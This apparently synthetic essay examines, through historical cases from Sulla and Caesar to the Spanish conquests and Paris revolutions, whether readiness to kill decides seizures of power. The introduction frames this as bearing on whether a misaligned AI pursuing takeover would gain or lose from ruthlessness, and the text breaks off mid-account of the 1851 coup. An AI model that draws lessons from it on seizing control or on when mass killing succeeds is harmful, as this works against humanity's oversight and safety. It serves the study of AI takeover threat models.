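# Willingness to Kill as a Deciding Factor in Seizures of Power, and What It Implies for Misaligned AI

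## What it means for one side to be readier to kill

A seizure of power is the taking of supreme authority in a state by means that the existing rules forbid. Generals have done it by marching on a capital, presidents by shutting a parliament, and crowds by filling the streets until the ruler left. Numbers, weapons and popular support explain much of who wins, but one claim is that a weaker side can take power if the stronger side will not kill to stop it. However, killing can also lose the killers the support they need.

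The usurper is the person or group trying to take power in this way. The defender is whoever holds power, lawfully or not, together with the forces they command. Neither term implies praise or blame, so a crowd that drives out a dictator is a usurper and the dictator is the defender.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People who study AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, look at seizures of power because some of them show how a side with less force beat one with more. They want to know whether having no scruples about killing would help a misaligned AI or hurt it by turning people against it.

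### Coups, self-coups and legitimacy

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the ruler. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, trace the word to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used it for bold and lawless acts by princes in desperate situations, supposedly for the general good. After the French Revolution, writers also began to use it for acts against rulers. Cold War scholars mostly reserved it for acts by the armed forces, but more recent definitions include civilian officials again.

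Naudé's sense survives in the term "self-coup", which means an attempt by a ruler who took office lawfully to seize powers the law denies them. The standard example is Alberto Fujimori's closing of Peru's Congress in 1992. The distinction affects who must be ready to kill. A ruler facing an ordinary coup needs some soldiers to fire on other soldiers. In a self-coup, the ruler is the usurper and already commands the army, while the defenders may be a parliament or a court with almost no armed guards.

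*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* counts a coup attempt only if the plotters take a visible step, such as moving troops or announcing the ruler's fall on the radio, and counts it as a success only if the ruler loses power during the event itself. Rules like these exclude plots that officers dropped because they expected the palace guard to shoot.

Legitimacy is the belief, among the people who are supposed to obey, that a person or government has the right to rule. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume argued that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers can rely only on opinion. He distinguished an opinion of right from an opinion of interest, which is the belief that the government brings general advantages and that no other that could easily replace it would bring more. Even a Roman emperor who drove his subjects like cattle, he argued, had to lead his own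 guards "like men, by their opinion". Fear was not enough either, because a tyrant can physically overpower only a few people himself and needs others to make him frightening.

Backlash is the loss of support, obedience or allies that a side suffers because of its own violence. If Hume was right, backlash is most dangerous when it comes from the ruler's own armed men.

### Force, unity and knowledge

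Willingness to use violence is the readiness to order or carry out killing. A well-armed ruler who is willing to kill can still fall because his weapons are useless to him, his forces have split, or he does not know what is going on, so his fall alone does not show that he was unwilling.

Early in the sixteenth century, Pope Julius II set out to remove Giovanpagolo Baglioni, tyrant of Perugia. He entered the city with only a bodyguard, although Baglioni had gathered many soldiers there to defend himself. Baglioni let the pope lead him away and install a governor. Machiavelli writes in his *Discourses*, in the chapter *That men seldom know how to be wholly good or wholly bad*, that the prudent men in the pope's party could not understand why Baglioni submitted when he plainly had the means to resist.

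A count of a ruler's troops may include some he is unable to use. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who ruled Tunisia until January 2011, feared a military coup so much that for decades he was reluctant to let his army out even to train, according to Sharan Grewal's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution* in New Lines Magazine.

Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd may be afraid of fighting other units rather than unwilling to kill demonstrators. *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) compared ten crises between 2000 and 2011 in which huge and mostly peaceful crowds demanded a president's removal, the police could not cope, and the president turned to the army. It coded seven armies as refusing to repress the protests and three as obeying. In three of the seven refusals (Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004), some units had been prepared to carry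 out the order but stood down when they saw that they might have to fight colleagues who could shoot back. In Serbia and Georgia, the presidents had helped to create these divisions by promoting loyalists and shutting out everyone else to protect themselves against coups.

Ignorance can also bring down a ruler who is ready to use force. Wolf (2025), in *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse*, reconstructed Ben Ali's last day in power, 14 January 2011, from recorded telephone calls, testimony, video and interviews. On her account, a security official defected because he wrongly thought Ben Ali was at the airport to flee. Ben Ali then joined his family on a plane to Saudi Arabia, believing he could soon return, but Tunisians thought he had fled. Grewal adds that at about 8.20 that evening Ben Ali rang his army chief from the plane to ask whether it was safe to come back. His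 forces, including the army, had already killed protesters, so reluctance to kill on his part does not explain his fall.

### Three decisions behind a shot

Before anyone fires on a usurper, the ruler has to give the order, commanders have to pass it on, and soldiers have to obey it. Opponents of a regime can try to influence each of these people separately. Nennstiel (2025) describes how a nonviolent movement can dissuade the authorities from ordering a crackdown, get police and soldiers to refuse to carry it out, and turn the repression to its advantage once it has begun.

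A ruler may hold back from killing because he thinks it wrong, expects a court to try him for it later, judges that troops in the capital are a greater danger to him than the crowd, or doubts that anyone would obey. A retired Tunisian general, Mohamed Ali El Bekri, claimed that Ben Ali and his army chief both knew that soldiers would not carry out an order to fire on Tunisians. He said this after the event, and it flatters the army, so it proves little. If it is true, though, the scruples of ordinary soldiers kept anyone from giving the order, and an observer would see only a ruler who showed restraint.

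Commanders normally have a duty to obey orders. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1890 that an army's "law is that of obedience", as quoted in The Conversation's *Why soldiers can’t claim conscientious objection if ordered to suppress protests*. Open defiance is therefore rare and risky, and Pion-Berlin's *Military Dissent and Protest* describes armies resisting by staying in barracks or avoiding direct clashes with civilians. Refusal to fire includes this kind of evasion as well as open disobedience.

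Pion-Berlin and colleagues examined what led commanders to disobey in the ten crises, and coded seven of the armies as disobedient. All seven considered policing crowds improper work for soldiers, and six put their duty to the people above their duty to the regime. Five had grievances over pay, equipment or budgets, and two more had partial ones. In four cases, the order had no legal basis or the president invoked none. In three, splits within the services hindered compliance. The study found none of these conditions in Bolivia (2003), Iran (2009) or Bahrain (2011), where the army obeyed.

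The pattern may be too clean, because the coding was based not only on past practice but also on armies' own statements about their loyalties. Generals who have decided to abandon a president have good reason to say they serve the people.

An officer who expects the regime to fall may refuse to kill for fear of prosecution, but the same fear may lead an officer responsible for earlier killings to fight on. This helps explain why Good Authority, a political science site, lists offers of immunity for past abuses among the influences on whether officers defect.

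Soldiers in the street face the choice to kill most directly. Some cannot bring themselves to shoot unarmed people. For others, fear of their own side outweighs their reluctance to shoot. In Bolivia, at least one front-line soldier was shot for refusing orders. Two of the three obedient armies in the ten crises contained conscripts, even though conscripts come from the same families as the crowd and might be expected to refuse more often than volunteers.

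Doubt about who will win may matter more than either. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* argues that even badly treated troops are unlikely to defect if they think the state can survive the uprising. Each soldier's guess about the outcome depends on what he expects the others to do. The researcher Gallopin, whose findings appear in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, concludes that a few people who act decisively can sway a whole army. He warns against attributing a mutiny to long-standing grievances, which is in some tension with Pion-Berlin and colleagues' emphasis on material complaints.

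The three decisions also affect one another. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Sudan and Myanmar, appeals to soldiers’ conscience* reports that in 2019 enough Sudanese soldiers refused to shoot demonstrators that the high command, fearing wider defections, abandoned the dictator Omar al-Bashir. The generals could have made that decision without sharing the soldiers' reluctance to shoot.

### Conscience and calculation

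Restraint is holding back from violence one could use, for any reason. It is moral when the actor thinks the violence is wrong, and calculated when the actor judges that it would not serve their interests. A ruthless actor lacks moral restraint but can still have calculated restraint, and will avoid a massacre they expect to bring ruin as carefully as someone who thinks it wrong.

This limits what any historical case can show. Suppose a defender with superior forces gives way because he expects his regiments to mutiny. A ruthless defender with the same regiments and expectations would have given way too. A case suggests that ruthlessness would have changed the result only if the defender held back because of his conscience.

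It is hard to tell from outside whether conscience or fear stops someone from killing. Machiavelli was sure that conscience had not stopped Baglioni, since a man who lived in incest with his sister and had murdered his kinsmen to gain power could have no virtuous impulse left. This inference is weak, because people who commit one kind of crime can still recoil from another, and many would have seen violence against a pope as a special kind. Baglioni may just as well have feared that if he killed Julius, who had the whole College of Cardinals with him, every Catholic power would attack Perugia. Machiavelli concluded that men do not know how to be splendidly wicked, and shrink from crimes that have some greatness in them. He did concede that Baglioni "durst not" do it, which is closer to fear than to conscience.

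The same uncertainty appears in the ten crises. Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador all had laws that let the president call on the army in an emergency, but in all three the army stayed out. Pion-Berlin and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The officers' sense of what soldiers are for may have been strong enough to override the law, or they may have bet that the president would lose and expected his successor to be grateful. The most informative cases are those in which conscience conflicted with advantage, and someone who expected to win by firing still did not fire.

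One person's conscience can also affect another person's decisions. A ruler with no scruples must still consider the scruples of his troops and of the foreign governments that arm him, so his own ruthlessness removes only one obstacle.

### How to tell whether willingness decided a case

Three questions help in judging whether a side yielded because it was less willing to kill. Did that side have usable force? Was the order to fire withheld, or given and disobeyed? What happened in a similar case where the corresponding side did fire?

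Usable force means armed units that are near enough, equipped for the task and not about to fight one another. Baglioni's soldiers at Perugia seem to have met that standard. The loyal units in Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine did not, or not for long, so the fall of those presidents is weaker evidence about willingness to kill than it appears.

It is harder to establish whether soldiers were ordered to shoot and refused, because armies and revolutionaries both like stories of noble refusal. Researchers have recorded a refusal in Tunisia that probably never happened. Signé and Smida state in *Actions of the Tunisian Army in Gafsa in 2008* that the army chief, Rachid Ammar, refused Ben Ali's order to shoot protesters on 12 January 2011. Pion-Berlin and colleagues also coded Tunisia as a case of refusal. But Ammar told a military court that April that he had received no such order. Ben Ali had told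 the army to guard buildings, and it complied, which freed the police to confront the crowds. A blogger, Yassine Ayari, has since said that he invented the refusal to unsettle the regime. Grewal, writing in New Lines Magazine, could not confirm that Ayari was the story's only source. Ammar's denial is still credible, because it meant giving up a hero's reputation and Wolf found no evidence to contradict it.

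The evidence on the lower ranks is less clear. Grewal found that soldiers posted at police stations and party offices often looked away when protesters attacked, while Wolf stresses that the army backed Ben Ali to the end. Either way, the rumour led some police and national guardsmen to think the army had deserted them, and they handed in their weapons on 13 January. Tunisia is therefore a case of false belief and partial evasion, which reduces the number of armies that defied a president's order in the ten crises from seven to six.

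The only way to learn whether firing would have worked is to look at cases where the defender did fire. Scholars generally think it often works. Katharine Chorley argued in her book on armies and revolutions, reviewed in The Spectator's *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), that the stance of the armed forces generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. Barany (2013), in *Armies and Revolutions*, starts from much the same premise. The ten crises fit it fairly well. All seven presidents whose armies were coded as refusing fell from power. Of the three leaders whose armies obeyed, the rulers of Iran and Bahrain stayed in power and the president of Bolivia did not.

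That comparison cannot settle the matter, because officers are most likely to desert a president who is already losing, and so may refuse because they expect him to fall. It is better to compare the same army at two moments. *The Army's Decision to Repress* tries this with Tunisia, asking why soldiers repressed a revolt in the Gafsa mining basin in 2008 but refused to do so in 2011. It answers that by 2011 the balance of power had shifted so that the army had more to gain by backing the population. The design is sensible, because soldiers' moral views are unlikely to change much in three years, while their prospects may. But the paper assumes that the army refused in 2011, which Ammar denied. The army fired in 2008, but Ben Ali seems never to have asked its commander to do the same in 2011.

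## Killing and sparing rivals from Sulla to the conquest of Peru

Between 88 and 43 BC, the winners of Rome's civil wars went from killing defeated rivals to pardoning them, and then back to killing them. These cases are easier to compare than cases from different countries because they share one city and one political class. The comparison is still rough, because each winner knew what had happened to the previous one.

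### Sulla's march and his death lists

In 88 BC the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla held the command of a war against Mithridates, king of Pontus. The war promised rich plunder, and Sulla's older rival Gaius Marius wanted to lead it. Followers of the tribune Publius Sulpicius drew daggers on both consuls and killed Sulla's son-in-law, and Sulpicius then passed a law giving the command to Marius.

Sulla responded by marching on Rome with six legions, about 35,000 men according to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*. No Roman army had ever invaded the city. Appian's *Civil Wars*, written in the second century AD, reports that every senior officer but one deserted Sulla because they would not lead an army against their own country. The ordinary soldiers stayed because they wanted plunder from the war in the east and feared that Marius would take other troops instead.

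Marius and Sulpicius had few scruples about killing, but they had no army. The Senate, which Plutarch's *Life of Sulla* says they controlled, sent two praetors to forbid Sulla's advance. When Sulla arrived, Marius and Sulpicius fought him with hastily armed forces and offered freedom to any slave who joined them, but none did. Residents threw missiles from the rooftops until Sulla threatened to burn their houses. The defenders lacked usable force, apparently because they had relied on a taboo to keep the legions out. Sulla gained his advantage by being the first to break it, and he killed rather few people in doing so.

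That advantage did not last. The following year the consul Cinna, whom the Senate had deposed, won over an army of his own. Appian says he did so by tearing his clothes and throwing himself on the ground before the soldiers. While Sulla was in the east, Cinna and Marius took Rome and killed several of their leading opponents.

Sulla came back, won a second civil war in 82 BC, and published lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward, a practice called proscription. The state confiscated the victims' property, and anyone who hid a listed person risked punishment. Thein, in *Defining Proscription*, counts three opening lists of 80, 220 and 220 names, and says that some estimates put the final total at around 2,000. Appian gives about 40 senators and 1,600 knights, the wealthy order below the Senate. One ancient source gives 4,700, a figure Mommsen accepted, arguing that the lists stayed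 open for months and included people of lower rank. These totals leave out the killings at Praeneste, a town that had held out against Sulla, where he pardoned the Roman prisoners and massacred the Samnites and the local men.

The killings gave Sulla property he could use to build a large body of supporters. He settled the soldiers of 23 legions on land in Italy, much of it confiscated, which they could be sure of keeping only while his arrangements stood. He also freed more than 10,000 slaves of the proscribed and made them citizens. In 79 BC he gave up the dictatorship, dismissed his bodyguard and walked about the forum with a few friends, and he died of a fever the next year.

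The killings had made Sulla safe, but they did not protect the constitution he said he was repairing. According to Appian, the consul Lepidus promised to give the Italians back their land and brought an army to Rome, where the other consul defeated him. In Spain, Sertorius, a governor from the losing side, fought on for about eight years. In 70 BC Pompey and Crassus, who had both fought for Sulla, restored the powers he had taken from the tribunes.

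### Caesar's pardons

As war with Julius Caesar approached, Cicero predicted in a letter to his friend Atticus that Caesar, if he won, would kill leading men as Cinna had and plunder the rich as Sulla had. Caesar invaded Italy in 49 BC and did neither. He released the senators he captured at Corfinium and explained why in a letter to two of his agents (reproduced in *Caesar's ‘Programme’*, Canfora 2013). He wrote that cruelty had never let anyone escape hatred or keep a victory for long, except Sulla, whom he did not intend to copy. He called mercy "a new way of conquering". The letter presents his restraint as calculated, although he may also have thought the killing wrong.

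The policy worked quickly. *Caesar's Leniency* (2021), the first systematic collection of Caesar's pardons in the civil war, finds that enemies rushed to accept them and never refused one he actually offered. Many felt little gratitude, and some went straight back to fighting him. Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, names only three opponents who died outside battle, two of whom had taken up arms again after a pardon. He adds that people believed Caesar had not wanted even these deaths. Later Caesar let all the remaining exiles come home, hold office and command armies.

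In March 44 BC a group of senators stabbed Caesar to death. His mercy was at most part of the reason. The leaders, Marcus Brutus and Cassius, had fought for Pompey and been pardoned, and some of Caesar's supporters joined because they resented how much he had given to former enemies. But Decimus Brutus and Trebonius, who were also in the plot, had been Caesar's own generals and had never needed a pardon. Appian attributes to Marcus Brutus and Cassius envy of Caesar's power and a wish to restore the old form of government, and they could have had both motives without ever having been his prisoners. Caesar had also become dictator for life, whereas Sulla had resigned. Executing his captives would have removed some of the assassins but not Decimus Brutus, and it would probably have prolonged the war.

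### The triumvirs go back to killing

In 43 BC Caesar's heir Octavian, Mark Antony and a younger Lepidus agreed to share power as triumvirs, a board of three. Appian preserves the edict with which they revived proscription. In it they argued that Caesar had been killed by men he had spared, and that they preferred "to anticipate our enemies". They did not mention that some of the assassins had been on Caesar's side all along, or that they needed money for a war against Marcus Brutus and Cassius, who had more than twenty legions in the east and were collecting the taxes of Asia. According to Appian, the triumvirs condemned some people for their wealth and others for their handsome villas, and traded the lives of their own relatives. He puts the number condemned at about 300 senators and 2,000 knights.

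Appian also explains why the city did not unite against the triumvirs. Before publishing any list, they sent men to kill twelve or seventeen prominent people without warning, including Cicero. Nobody knew who would be next, so everyone sheltered everyone else. Publishing the lists limited the backlash, because people who were not on them now knew they were safe as long as they did not help anyone who was. A free man could earn 25,000 drachmas for a head, and a slave could earn 10,000 and his freedom. Slaves, debtors and neighbours hunted the proscribed, some of whom feared their own wives and children as much as they feared the killers.

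The policy let the triumvirs march east without leaving enemies behind them, and in 42 BC they defeated Marcus Brutus and Cassius at Philippi. It did not settle who would rule, because the three then fell out, and Octavian was left without a rival only after he beat Antony at Actium in 31 BC. Air & Space Magazine's *The Hunt for Julius Caesar’s Assassins* concludes that the assassins had opened the way for another dictator. Appian, who wrote under Octavian's successors and so had reason to praise him, credits Octavian's character and good fortune with putting the government on a firm foundation.

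### Machiavelli's rule

Machiavelli tried to explain when cruelty helps a ruler keep power. In chapter 8 of *The Prince*, he describes Agathocles, a potter's son who called the senators and richest citizens of Syracuse to a meeting and had his soldiers kill them. Agathocles then ruled for years without a conspiracy among his citizens. Other cruel men could not hold a state even in peacetime, and Machiavelli thought the difference lay in how they used cruelty. He called cruelty well used when the ruler inflicts it "at one blow", needs it for his security, and does not persist in it unless he can turn it to his subjects' advantage, and badly used when it begins small and grows.

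Chapter 7 adds a way to remove the hatred. Cesare Borgia, the pope's son, had conquered the Romagna, a lawless region of central Italy, and put Remirro de Orco in charge of it with full powers. Remirro pacified it brutally, and people hated him for it. Borgia then had him killed and left the body in the square at Cesena one morning, beside a block and a bloody knife. Machiavelli writes that the sight left the people both satisfied and stunned. Borgia kept the order that Remirro had imposed while appearing to punish the cruelty.

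In chapter 17 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli argues that a prince who cannot be both loved and feared is safer being feared, because people break the ties of love whenever it suits them, while fear of punishment lasts. The prince must still avoid being hated, which Machiavelli thinks he can do by leaving his subjects' property and women alone and executing people only with a clear justification. He warns against taking property because men forget the death of a father sooner than the loss of an inheritance.

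The Roman cases partly support Machiavelli's advice. The enemies Caesar pardoned broke their ties to him when it suited them. The advice about property also explains the trouble after Sulla's death, when Lepidus could raise support by promising the Italians their land back. But Sulla had given that land to his veterans, which made them his firmest defenders. Machiavelli's maxim covers the enemies a ruler makes by taking property, but not the friends he makes by giving it to others.

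The evidence for the rule about one blow is weaker. Sulla kept adding names for months and extended the punishments to whole towns. He even killed Lucretius Ofella, the general who had won Praeneste for him, for standing for consul against his orders. By Machiavelli's standard this was cruelty badly used, yet Sulla died safe and still feared. The triumvirs promised to clear away their enemies "once for all", then kept extending their lists too. All three took part in the same killings, but Octavian ended as master of the Roman world, Antony killed himself after defeat, and Lepidus lost his power. Something other than the proscription must explain why their fates differed.

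Anyone planning a massacre also needs to know beforehand whether the cruelty will be well used. He can apply part of the rule by counting his armed enemies and judging whether he can reach them all at once (Sulla could not reach Sertorius). But whether he can then stop depends on how the survivors react, which he learns only after the killing. Necessity is no better a guide, because killers nearly always claim it, as Sulla did in 88 BC and the triumvirs did in their edict. If the ruler's survival is the only sign that cruelty was well used, the rule cannot predict which rulers will survive.

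Machiavelli's own examples show that killing rivals did not always keep a ruler safe. Oliverotto seized Fermo in nearly a single blow, by murdering his uncle and the leading citizens at a banquet. He was secure at home, but within a year Borgia lured him into a trap and had him strangled. Borgia in turn lost his state after his father died and he failed to prevent the election of Julius II, a man he had injured. Machiavelli comments that new favours do not make great men forget old injuries. That warning would have been useful to Caesar, who spared his enemies, but Borgia was far more ruthless and lost power anyway.

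### Three massacres in the Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, which some writers on AI takeover treat as a precedent, include three massacres that began in much the same way but had very different aftermaths. Each time, a small Spanish force attacked people who had gathered for a meeting or ceremony and were not expecting a fight.

In October 1519 Hernán Cortés stopped at Cholula, which the Latin American Research Centre describes as an independent polity on the edge of the Aztec heartland. In his letter to the king, Cortés (2004) says that a local woman warned his interpreter, Malinche, that the inhabitants planned to attack with a force sent by the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma. He locked the city's nobles in a room, had a gun fired as a signal, and killed more than 3,000 people in two hours. Francisco López de Gómara, who wrote a history in his favour, put the number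 at 6,000. The plot may have been real, but the evidence for it comes largely from Cortés's side, and his Tlaxcalan allies had already been warning him against the Cholulans. No rising followed, and Cortés marched on to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, where Moctezuma let him in and soon became his prisoner.

In May 1520, Cortés was away dealing with a rival Spanish expedition, and Pedro de Alvarado commanded the garrison he had left behind. On 22 May, during the festival of Toxcatl, the Spaniards and their allies closed in on unarmed dancers in the main temple precinct and killed them. Gaillemin (2020), in *Remembering the Toxcatl Massacre*, gives two versions. The Spaniards claimed that the festival was cover for a revolt. According to the Florentine Codex, an account by Nahua authors, the Spaniards themselves had ordered the ceremony to go ahead. After the massacre, the Mexica, the people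 of the city, immediately called their warriors to arms.

Cortés returned to find his men under siege. On 30 June they fled along a causeway. A Macmillan world history textbook puts the dead at some 600 Spaniards and several thousand Tlaxcalans, though other counts vary widely. The massacre had also made Moctezuma useless as a hostage. Weapons and Warfare's *Aztecs and Spanish Conquistadors*, a popular account, says that the Mexica deposed him, and that once they stopped obeying him, Cortés could no longer use him to control them.

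Francisco Pizarro gained more from the prisoner he took at Cajamarca, Peru, on 16 November 1532. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019) argues that this was the betrayal of a diplomatic meeting, not a battle. The Inca warlord Atahuallpa entered the town on a litter with a singing, unarmed bodyguard, though a few others in his retinue had slings. Many of his veterans were still in camp. The Spaniards were hiding in the buildings around the square, so frightened that one witness remembered men wetting themselves. On Pizarro's signal they charged, cut down the litter-bearers and seized Atahuallpa, then slaughtered those who could not escape. Sky HISTORY's *Pizarro massacres 5,000 Incans and takes Incan emperor hostage* puts the dead at 5,000, while Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xerez, put the number nearer 2,000.

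Pizarro kept Atahuallpa alive, let him hold court, and used him to collect a room full of gold and two of silver. He then executed him on thin evidence of a conspiracy and installed an Inca prince in his place. Atahuallpa had just won a civil war against his brother Huascar, whom Covey considers the legitimate ruler. Many of the people Pizarro needed already hated Atahuallpa, and the nobles of the Inca capital were not sorry to see him dead.

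Cortés had benefited from a similar division at Cholula, where his Tlaxcalan allies were enemies of the victims. At Toxcatl, the killers were living in the victims' own city, and the relatives of the dead nobles and warriors far outnumbered the garrison. Backlash depended less on how cruel the attack was than on who cared about the dead and whether those people could reach the killers.

Steel and horses do not explain these differences, because the Spaniards had both on all three occasions. In Tenochtitlan their cavalry, crossbows and guns failed to break the siege. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) presented Cajamarca as a demonstration of European advantages over the Inca army. Covey objects that most of that army never fought there. He prefers the older view, which he credits to William Prescott and John Hemming, that Cajamarca was one episode in a drawn-out conquest. Weapons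 still mattered, because a few dozen horsemen with steel swords could kill a crowd on foot far faster than the same number of men with clubs. The ambush would have been madness without horses and steel.

Disease and native allies did more to decide the wars as a whole. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards fled, and when they besieged it again in 1521, most of the attackers were native allies. In Peru, World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* attributes the death of the emperor Wayna Qhapaq in 1528 to a European epidemic that arrived before the Spaniards, and reports that 65 to 90 per cent of the population would die in some places. The war between his sons then split the empire. Pizarro caused neither the epidemic nor the civil war, and without them he would have faced a united state under an established ruler.

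The Spaniards won at Cajamarca through surprise, not because the other side was unwilling to kill. Atahuallpa had already taken Huascar prisoner, and World History Encyclopedia records the killing of Huascar's kin and supporters. Atahuallpa's men murdered Huascar himself after the ambush. Atahuallpa came without armed troops because he thought he was meeting people who had accepted him as their lord. Like Marius in 88 BC, he relied on a rule that his opponent was about to break. The trick was much less useful once people had seen it. In 1536 Manco, another Inca prince whom Pizarro had installed, raised a large army and besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for months.

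## Orders to fire in Paris, Petrograd, Rome and Munich, 1792 to 1923

Pizarro's men killed when he gave the signal. From the French Revolution onwards, rulers more often faced crowds in their own capitals and had to rely on conscripts, policemen and citizen militias, who might know people on the other side. In six confrontations between 1792 and 1923, armed men fired on orders, fired without orders, or never received orders. For each confrontation, the questions are whether the defenders had usable force, whether they were ordered to fire, and what happened to similar defenders who did fire.

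### The Tuileries, 10 August 1792

In August 1792 King Louis XVI of France shared power with an elected Legislative Assembly. The country was losing a war against Austria and Prussia, he had vetoed several of the Assembly's emergency measures, and many Parisians thought he wanted the enemy to win. On 1 August they learned that the allied commander had threatened to take revenge on the city if anyone harmed the royal family. During the night of 9 August radicals installed a new city government, and the next morning about 20,000 armed people advanced on the king's residence, the Tuileries Palace. Many belonged to the National Guard, the citizen militia, and others were volunteers from Marseille and Brittany.

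The palace had about 900 Swiss Guards, professional soldiers in French service, along with some armed courtiers and several battalions of National Guards. The National Guard's commander, the marquis de Mandat, had planned the defence, but the new city government summoned him to the city hall and a crowd killed him there.

Roederer, a senior official of the Paris department who spent the night in the palace, describes in *The "Second Revolution" of 10 August 1792* how the rest of the plan failed. A city prosecutor ordered away the guns that had been placed on the Pont-Neuf to keep two rebellious districts from joining forces. The queen wanted to fight. At the garden gate, a distressed gunner asked Roederer whether they would have to fire on their brothers, and Roederer replied that they would have to only if the crowd fired first. His colleagues told him that the National Guards in the courtyard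 were tormented by the same thought. According to Roederer, men in the courtyard unloaded their cannon as soon as they heard that they were to stay on the defensive.

Roederer then told the king that there were too few troops and that they might not be willing to fight. Louis objected that he had not seen many people outside. Roederer answered that the people outside had twelve cannon and that a huge crowd was coming, and the king walked across the garden with his family to take refuge with the Assembly. Roederer had a motive to claim that the state of the troops left him no other advice to give. But CHNM's *10 August 1792*, an American university history centre's commentary on a print of the attack, agrees that many defenders defected and that the king left when the artillery gave up.

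The Swiss stayed, and it is still disputed who fired first. A revolutionary account in CHNM's *Foundation of the Republic, August 10, 1792* claims that the Swiss greeted the attackers with cartridges as a sign of friendship, then shot them down from both sides at ten paces. The deputy Azéma, whose letter appears in CHNM's *The Attack on the Tuileries (10 August 1792) Text*, thought that aristocrats in the palace had tricked the Swiss into firing. But a man named Nicolay wrote the next day that the volunteers had fired first, and an officer named Diesbach testified that the Swiss had orders not to fire until the National Guard did.

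Louis heard the firing from the Assembly and sent a note telling the Swiss to lay down their arms and return to barracks. Their officers held the note back at first, because obeying it in the middle of a battle meant almost certain death, and produced it when ammunition ran low. The crowd killed many of the Swiss as they retreated through the garden, and about sixty more after taking them to the city hall as prisoners. The note looks like an act of conscience, but Louis may also have been yielding to pressure from the people sheltering him. According to *Louis XVI's Last Order*, a newspaper item in Papers Past, a Swiss company was advancing to free the royal family, and deputies and citizens begged the king to end the fighting.

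The number of dead is uncertain. The Swiss commander, who was ill that day, later reported that about 300 of his men were killed at the palace, while other counts give 600. Most estimates of the attackers' dead fall between 200 and 400, but CHNM puts the number at about twice the Swiss losses.

Events three years earlier are better evidence of the king's reluctance to kill. De Vallière's *Der Sturm auf die Tuilerien* (1940), an admiring history of Swiss soldiers in foreign service, recounts that as rioting spread in July 1789, Besenval, one of the king's generals, received no orders from him and pulled his troops back rather than clear the streets on his own responsibility. After the Bastille fell, Besenval and Marshal de Broglie wanted to march on Paris with 25,000 men. Louis refused because he did not want to shed his people's blood. He had an army nearby and generals eager to use it, but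 even a ruthless king might have failed, since the French Guards, the household regiment stationed in Paris, had already gone over to the crowd.

By August 1792 Louis had neither. His cease-fire note probably led to Swiss deaths, but it did not lose him the throne, because the Swiss were running out of ammunition against an enemy some twenty times their number. He lacked gunners who would fire. In July 1791 the National Guard had shot into a crowd of petitioners on the Champ de Mars, killing perhaps fifty, and republican agitation in Paris died down for months. In October 1795 the young general Napoleon Bonaparte helped defend the republican government in the Tuileries against some 25,000 insurgents. The defenders had only about 5,000 men, but they used their cannon and won in an afternoon. Unwillingness to fire did much to decide the contest of 1792, but the decisive refusal came from the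 National Guards, not from Louis. Napoleon, who had watched the 1792 attack, thought Louis could still have won the Guards over by appearing on horseback.

### The Boulevard des Capucines, February 1848

Louis-Philippe came to the French throne through a revolution in July 1830, with the support of the National Guard. By 1848 his chief minister, François Guizot, was refusing to extend the vote beyond a small class of wealthy taxpayers. The opposition campaigned by holding banquets to get around restrictions on political meetings. The government banned one planned for Paris on 22 February, and crowds took to the streets.

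The king had about 30,000 regular soldiers in the city and more than 3,000 Municipal Guards, a paid police force. He also nominally commanded the middle-class National Guard, which was larger than both. When he called it out on 23 February, many units shouted for reform and some stood between the troops and the demonstrators. That afternoon he dismissed Guizot, and people began to celebrate.

At about ten that night a crowd met a line of infantry outside the Foreign Ministry on the Boulevard des Capucines. A shot went off, and the soldiers fired a volley that killed about fifty people. Some contemporaries blamed the first shot on an accidental discharge, others on a sergeant protecting his officer from a man with a torch, and others on a republican agitator who wanted a massacre. None of these accounts includes a government order. Demonstrators piled bodies on a cart and took them through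 the streets by torchlight, calling for vengeance, and by morning Paris was full of barricades.

During the night Louis-Philippe gave command of the troops to Marshal Bugeaud, who wanted to fight and whom many Parisians blamed for a massacre in 1834. But he also asked Adolphe Thiers, an opposition politician who wanted to calm the city, to form a government. Bugeaud sent out columns at dawn. Within hours they had orders to stop firing, and soldiers standing among the crowds began to give up their weapons. Late in the morning the king rode out to inspect the National Guards at the palace, heard some of them shout for reform, and went back inside. He abdicated around midday in favour of his nine-year-old grandson, but the crowd invaded parliament and a republic followed. About 350 people died over the three days.

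Louis-Philippe began with more usable force than Louis XVI had on 10 August, but he lost most of it between midnight and noon. People were killed before anyone had decided to use lethal force. When the king did decide to fight, he let his ministers reverse the decision before the troops could carry it out. Bugeaud insisted afterwards that he could have won, but defeated generals often say this. The king's admirers credited him with a horror of civil war. He may have felt it, but the militia that had put him in power had also just shown by its shouts that it would no longer defend him, and a ruthless king would have drawn the same conclusion.

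### Louis-Napoléon's coup, December 1851

The new republic elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, as president in December 1848. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and in 1851 the National Assembly fell short of the majority needed to change that. He responded with a self-coup. Before dawn on 2 December, police arrested Thiers, the leading generals in parliament and dozens of other likely opponents in their beds. Posters announced that the president had dissolved the Assembly. About 220 deputies met in a district town hall and voted to remove him from office. Soldiers then marched them to prison.

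The president was the usurper, and he had almost all the force. Around 50,000 soldiers stood in or near Paris under commanders chosen for their loyalty, while perhaps 1,200 people eventually fought on the barricades. On 3 December troops killed Jean-Baptiste Baudin, a deputy who was trying to raise the workers of the Faubourg Saint-Antoine. The interior minister, Charles de Morny, then pulled the troops back overnight so that the rebels would build barricades and gather behind them, where the army could crush them all at once instead of tiring itself out in small clashes.

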